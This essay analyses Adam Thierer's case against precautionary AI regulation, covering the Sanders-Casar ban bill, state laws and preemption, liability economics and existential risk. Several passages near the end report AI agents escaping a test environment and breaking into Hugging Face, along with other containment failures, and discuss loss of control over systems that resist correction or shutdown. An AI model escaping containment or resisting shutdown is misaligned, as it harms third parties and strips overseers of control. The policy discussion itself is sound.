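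Some other arguments in the R Street essay are weaker. Thierer and Thielman cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That shows how much investment a pause could disrupt, but the loss to society would be the benefits of that investment, not the amount spent. They also see a contradiction between restricting AI and using its profits to pay for public programmes, and suggest that Sanders may really want control. But governments routinely tax and restrict the same industry, as with alcohol, and his motives do not determine whether the danger is real.

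People who want much more regulation than Thierer does have also rejected the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) still wanted an agency and thought a temporary pause of several years might be necessary, but he opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. But Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, had endorsed the bill.

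As part of the sponsors' case, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office pointed out in its announcement that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their systems outgrew their safeguards. It said that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. Such commitments are a form of soft law, which Thierer generally prefers to statutes, so whether companies keep them also bears on his position.

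Some of the industry's leaders had by then asked for a slower pace. In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, summarises its three proposals: outside evaluators with ongoing access to every frontier company, common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf thought the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, a complaint that resembles Thierer's argument about incumbents. But Karpf wants stronger government enforcement, and he argued that evaluators whom a company invites in cannot restrain it without government backing.

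A month before Amodei's essay, Thierer had discussed the pace of AI development with the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller and Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute. According to R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026), they considered whether existing laws and liability could deal with AI's harms without giving governments broad authority over which models companies release. Under Thierer's principle, a company may slow down or invite evaluators in whenever it likes, but a law requiring either would need a compelling case.

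### State laws and the patchwork argument

In the TIME article, Thierer said that much of the action on AI would be "in the agencies, in the courts, at the state level". He and his co-author had counted more than 80 state and local measures on AI in 2023. Two years later, state legislators were introducing more than a thousand AI bills in a single session. Most bills never become law, but Thierer warned that those that passed would create a patchwork of conflicting rules. He proposes preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

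The best example is Colorado's 2024 law on AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. The law required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses that used the systems also had to assess their effects, tell the people concerned, and offer a way to appeal against an unfavourable decision.

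Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. An employer using it under Colorado's 2024 law would need an impact assessment and an appeals process. In New York City, the employer needs an independent bias audit no more than a year old and must publish a summary of the results. Illinois has its own law on discrimination and notice when employers use AI. The vendor has to prepare different documents for each place for the same software, and a small vendor has fewer sales over which to spread its legal costs.

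Thierer's other objection is that discrimination in hiring was already illegal, so a rejected applicant could use existing law. The R Street Institute essay on licensing had also argued that audits of algorithms are subjective, because no scientific method can rank values such as privacy, accuracy and safety. But rejected applicants can sue only if they suspect that something went wrong, and they may never know that a program was involved. Colorado's duty to notify people would make after-the-fact remedies easier to use. It is also the kind of disclosure rule that Thierer prefers to a restriction, so his case is stronger against the law's impact assessments than against its notices.

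Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, also had doubts about the law. He signed it reluctantly, asked legislators to improve it and worried about a patchwork of state rules. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Thierer can take this as evidence that the state acted too soon, but it also shows legislators noticing a problem and responding before the law had cost anyone much, which is how Wildavsky thought people learn.

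### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI for ten years. States could still have enforced laws that treated AI like any other technology. A rejected job applicant could still have sued an employer under an ordinary discrimination law, for example, but Colorado could not have enforced its AI-specific duties. This closely matches Thierer's preference for general laws and after-the-fact remedies, and he supported a moratorium in testimony to a House subcommittee the same month. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Thierer testified in the House again that September and urged Congress to act against the patchwork of state AI laws.

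He cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent, but that Act barred certain taxes and did not stop states from regulating the internet in other ways. In 2002, while it was in force, California passed the country's first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and every other state had followed by 2018. The Act does show that Congress can hold back the states to protect a young technology. It also shows that a temporary measure can last, since Congress repeatedly extended the Act before making it permanent, but it provides little support for suspending a whole category of consumer protection laws.

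Section 230 is a closer precedent because it overrides conflicting state laws, but it gives a definite answer to one legal question. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules on AI without replacing them with federal ones. Thierer could reply that general laws would fill the gap, but that assumes general laws are enough, which is the point in dispute.

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in his own congressional testimony for letting states experiment. The history of data breach laws supports him. One state tried a rule, others copied and changed it, and companies learned to live with the differences, though at some cost. Ironically, Thierer wants trial and error for technology but much less for law. If nobody can predict the effects of a new product, it is hard to see how Congress could predict which of fifty regulatory approaches will work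 best.

Thierer's best answer is that some state experiments affect people in other states. An employer can follow Colorado's rules for its Colorado staff and different rules elsewhere, but a developer cannot easily train a separate frontier model for each state. A demanding law in California could therefore shape the models that people use in Ohio, although Ohioans have no vote in California. This is a good reason for Congress to set the rules for building frontier models, but a weaker reason to stop Colorado from regulating how local employers use them.

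### Preemption since December 2025

After the moratorium failed, its supporters tried other routes. The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, a House bill introduced in September 2025 and listed by Congress Docket, proposed a national plan for AI and a temporary moratorium on certain state laws. By 19 December the House had referred it to a dozen committees.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. AIP's *States’ Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* records a Senate bill, introduced on 17 December, that would bar federal funding for the order. Its co-sponsors were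 all Democrats except for one independent.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and a ruling against Colorado would not necessarily affect Illinois. Only Congress can provide the broad preemption that Thierer wants, and a bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so its supporters have to bargain. In June 2026 Thierer rejected a bargain in which Congress would have passed online safety bills in exchange for preemption. His refusal was consistent with his principle, but it made a deal harder to reach. In September Cappelletti described Congress as struggling to agree on AI regulation much milder than the Sanders-Casar bill.

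Since the November 2026 midterm elections, the debate has moved further from what Thierer wants. Reason reports that Casar now favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thinks some Republicans might support it. His call for a ban came a day after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

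A law like Casar's would apply in every state, so Thierer cannot use the patchwork argument against it. That argument supports a single national rule, whether permissive or strict. To oppose a national ban, he has to return to his case against prior approval.

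## Can harms be left until afterwards if AI could cause a catastrophe?

Some AI researchers fear that people could lose control of advanced systems that pursue unintended aims, and be unable to correct them or shut them down. In the worst case, everyone would die. Three parts of Thierer's five-part test for when precaution makes sense favour it here, because the harm would be physical, irreversible and catastrophic. The other two parts are whether the harm is highly probable and whether it is immediate, and experts disagree about both.

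*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a survey of AI experts in which the median estimate of existential risk was about 10 per cent. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. By contrast, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as an incoherent idea, and they expect AI to transform society over decades. All of these are judgements, because there are no past cases to settle the matter. Even an agreed figure of 10 per cent would not be "highly probable" in the ordinary sense, and a strict reader of Thierer's table would count it against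 precaution.

### Thierer on existential risk

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, listed the same five features, but this time he joined them with "or" and added direct threats to life and limb. Taken literally, this means any one of them could be enough to justify precaution. But he wrote only that precaution is "most justifiable" in such cases, so he may have meant that the case grows stronger as more of the features apply. Loss of control makes a stronger case for precaution on either reading than it would if a harm had to have all five features.

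Thierer accepted that some precautionary regulation might be needed to avoid the risks of killer robots, such as armed drones that choose their own targets. He thought everyone would agree that these risks are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic in nature", and he did not first ask whether the harm was probable or immediate. Loss of control over AI has the same three features, so to be consistent he would seem to have to accept some precaution there too.

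Thierer distinguishes drones from AI mainly by how easily governments can control them. Inspectors can track drones, whereas code is intangible, and he argued that researchers could do AI work at home on ordinary computers. This argument is about whether precaution would work, so he could make it even if he thought the danger was large. It is weaker for frontier models, which for now need thousands of chips.

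He also replied to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose work he considered the most important on the subject. Bostrom had written that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error". Thierer answered that this does not automatically make precaution the right default, because stopping technological development would end invention almost everywhere, which would itself be a catastrophe. This is a good answer to a total halt, but Bostrom's narrower proposal was to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Thierer rejected Bostrom's suggestion of global surveillance, for much the same reasons he later gave against licences. He saw more merit in restricting access to dangerous materials, deterring wrongdoers and assessing risks more carefully, at least for killer robots.

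Thierer expected little from treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale, and more than 30 countries refused to sign the 1997 treaty against land mines. A country that gave up powerful AI might also expose itself to rivals that kept it. He recommended constant communication between governments and developers, voluntary codes and small coalitions of countries. He also suggested an international body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could certify good practice. Such a body could spread useful methods quickly, but it could not force a company to stop.

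Thierer compared today's warnings with those of the early Cold War. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that human life might end before the century did unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. No such government emerged, and humanity survived. The comparison counts against the claim that only a world government can save us. It gives little support to a permissive default, since nobody could freely buy uranium and build a bomb. Thierer noted that nobody can say how much treaties helped and how much the enormous cost of nuclear weapons did. That cost would not hold back software in the same way. If so, AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, but it also lacks one of the things that may have kept people safe.

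Thierer went further in a Technology Liberation Front post that September, contrasting the "very real existential risk" of authoritarian control over computation with the hypothetical risk of powerful AI. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, called 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI. Governments have a long record of repression, whereas AI has not escaped human control on a large scale. But Thierer is also forecasting when he links AI licences to catastrophic tyranny, and he does not require the same evidence for that forecast.

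### When does the threat of a lawsuit prevent harm?

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, explains when the threat of damages prevents harm. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no official has to identify them.

Shavell saw two advantages in liability. Companies usually know more than regulators about their own activities, and a liability system costs little to run when nobody has been hurt. He also saw a case for regulation, because a company may not have enough money to pay for the harm, or may escape a lawsuit because the harm affects many people slightly, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to its source. He concluded that society often does best to use both.

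The damages from a catastrophe caused by AI could easily exceed any company's assets, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. Developers' superior knowledge is also worth less than usual, because MacCarthy and Beier are right that companies cannot yet ensure that the models they test will behave as intended. Developers still know more than a regulator would, which is an argument for making them share what they know.

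Suppose a company has $10 billion, and its next AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, an expected harm of $1 billion. The company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million. A precaution that costs $300 million would remove the risk entirely. Society would be $700 million better off on average if the company bought it, but the company would spend $300 million to save $100 million in expected liability, so it refuses. The precaution would be worth buying only if the company had at least $30 billion to lose.

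Liability still does some good in this example, since the company would buy a $50 million precaution that worked equally well. A regulator could also make things worse. An official who mistakenly thought the risk was 5 per cent might demand a $2 billion precaution, which is twice the actual expected harm.

Compulsory insurance could close this gap. If the law made the company insure itself for the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $1 billion without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so the company would spend the $300 million. It would not buy that much insurance voluntarily, because most of the cover would protect other people. The insurer would also need to estimate the risk, check the precaution and have $100 billion available. And if a company could not operate without insurance, insurers would in effect be licensing companies, although they would be private and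 compete with each other.

Punitive damages could help if courts imposed them for smaller accidents before a catastrophe, since after one the company has nothing left to pay them with. Suppose the same carelessness also creates a 10 per cent chance of a smaller accident costing $1 billion. Ordinary damages for both risks raise the expected liability to $200 million, which is still less than the precaution costs. If a court would add $2 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the expected liability rises to $400 million and the precaution becomes worth buying. This works only if small accidents tend to come before large ones and have the same causes.

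### A model in which waiting pays

Acemoglu and Lensman, two economists at MIT, asked how fast a society should adopt a technology that promises faster growth but might turn out to be very harmful. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster lies ahead. If one happens, some of the industries that switched can go back, but others are stuck with the damage. Before a disaster, an industry should switch only if

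G > μ × λ × η × L

G is the extra output from switching now. On the other side, μ is the current belief that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, η is the chance of being stuck, and L is the total future loss to an industry that is stuck. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05, and η is one half. Multiplying μ, λ and η gives 0.005, so at the start the yearly gain must exceed half of 1 per cent of the potential loss.

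Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. By their formula, the estimated probability of a disaster falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 such years, and to about 3 per cent after 40. Industries should therefore adopt the new technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

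If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth favours slower adoption here because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little compared with the much larger benefits still to come. But when an industry's potential damage is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can also be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

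Thierer's best reply is Wildavsky's argument that people learn by trying. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, society discovers the danger at the same rate however few industries use the technology, so it can learn by waiting. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use a technology safely, which could justify experiments in a few industries, but they say it might also increase the risk. It also matters that in their example the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing at first, and that there is no rival country that might adopt it sooner. I would not read the 40 or 60 years as a recommendation for AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn against reading too much into their results.

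Companies bear only part of the damage they cause, so in the model they adopt the technology too quickly. A tax on using it could correct this. A government could also let low-risk industries choose when to adopt it while making the most dangerous ones wait. Thierer also prefers rules for particular uses to rules for AI in general, but making an industry wait is still a form of prior approval.

The economist Joshua Gans reached a conclusion closer to Thierer's. In his model of regulation under uncertainty about harm, after-the-fact instruments, particularly liability, "outperform ex ante restrictions in many scenarios". He concludes that regulation should respond to new information. A court can wait to see what happened, while prior restrictions rely on what people know at the start. That is an advantage when people can survive the harm and the company can pay for it, but it does not solve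 Shavell's problem of a company that cannot pay.

### Who should have to justify what?

Rosner and Bakir object to the hostile way in which advocates of permissionless innovation frame precaution. A table in Thierer's 2016 edition, for example, pairs precaution with "stasis" and "fear of risk and uncertainty", and permissionless innovation with "dynamism" and the embrace of risk. But precaution need not come from fear. The decision-maker in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is indifferent to risk and considers only expected gains and losses, yet she still waits. In Thierer's defence, he also writes in the chapter containing that table that precaution may be far wiser when families, businesses and other groups choose it for themselves. He objects to governments imposing it on everyone.

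The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would reverse Thierer's burden of proof for high-risk AI. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they proposed "unlawfulness by default", under which developers would have to show in advance that a system was, among other things, accurate and not discriminatory. Thierer replied that such a mandate would greatly limit innovation. The proposal suits a program that ranks job applicants, because an auditor can test the program on past applications. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot foresee, and so cannot justify, every use. Thierer's objection is therefore strongest for the systems that might cause a catastrophe, but wrongly releasing one of them could also do the most harm.

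Approval before release might come too late anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MacCarthy and Beier point out that the public did not yet have access to the models involved, so safeguards on released products could not have prevented the harm. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. They argue that companies will not slow down on their own because each fears a permanent loss if its rivals race ahead.

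Thierer could answer that people could learn from this error. MacCarthy and Beier themselves say that controls available at the time might have contained the models, and companies could adopt better ones without a new law. Officials make such mistakes too. LawAI (2026), an institute that studies law and AI, lists the British government's AI Security Institute among the organisations that announced serious containment failures that summer, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, and trial and error is harder to defend when the errors harm people who are not running the trial.

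Narayanan and Kapoor offer Thierer more support because they oppose drastic controls without dismissing the dangers of AI. They argue that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that restricting the spread of AI depends on a single chokepoint, with no other defense if it fails, whereas resilience "distributes defenses across society".

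Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to invest heavily in resilience rather than leave things alone, and they warn that governments that don't may later have to take more extreme and less effective measures. A critic can reply that no amount of resilience helps with a disaster that nobody survives. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such a disaster is unlikely, and that defences against hackers, for example, are useful whoever is right. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality* (2026), treat transformative AI as a serious possibility and take a related position, that governments should avoid overregulating now but build up their capacity to act later. Thierer could accept much of this, though he would probably worry that officials with new powers would use them.

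### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Thierer's principle depends on this kind of after-the-fact enforcement, and a release licence would have missed the harm in this case.

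The allegations are unproven, but the suit shows that a state can identify a defendant and bring a case within four months. A ruling could show whether courts will hold a developer responsible for what its agents do during testing, and what counts as adequate care, though a settlement could leave both questions open. If California won under general law, Thierer could say that existing law was enough, but a win under a law written for AI would support the case for more such laws. A defeat would also be ambiguous, because the court might find a gap in the law or decide that OpenAI had been careful enough.

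Even a clear victory would be weak evidence about loss of control, because Hugging Face survived, investigators could reconstruct what had happened, and OpenAI still exists to pay damages. Punitive damages for a small accident could help prevent a large one by persuading developers to contain their agents better. But the case could take years, and companies will be testing more capable models long before it ends.
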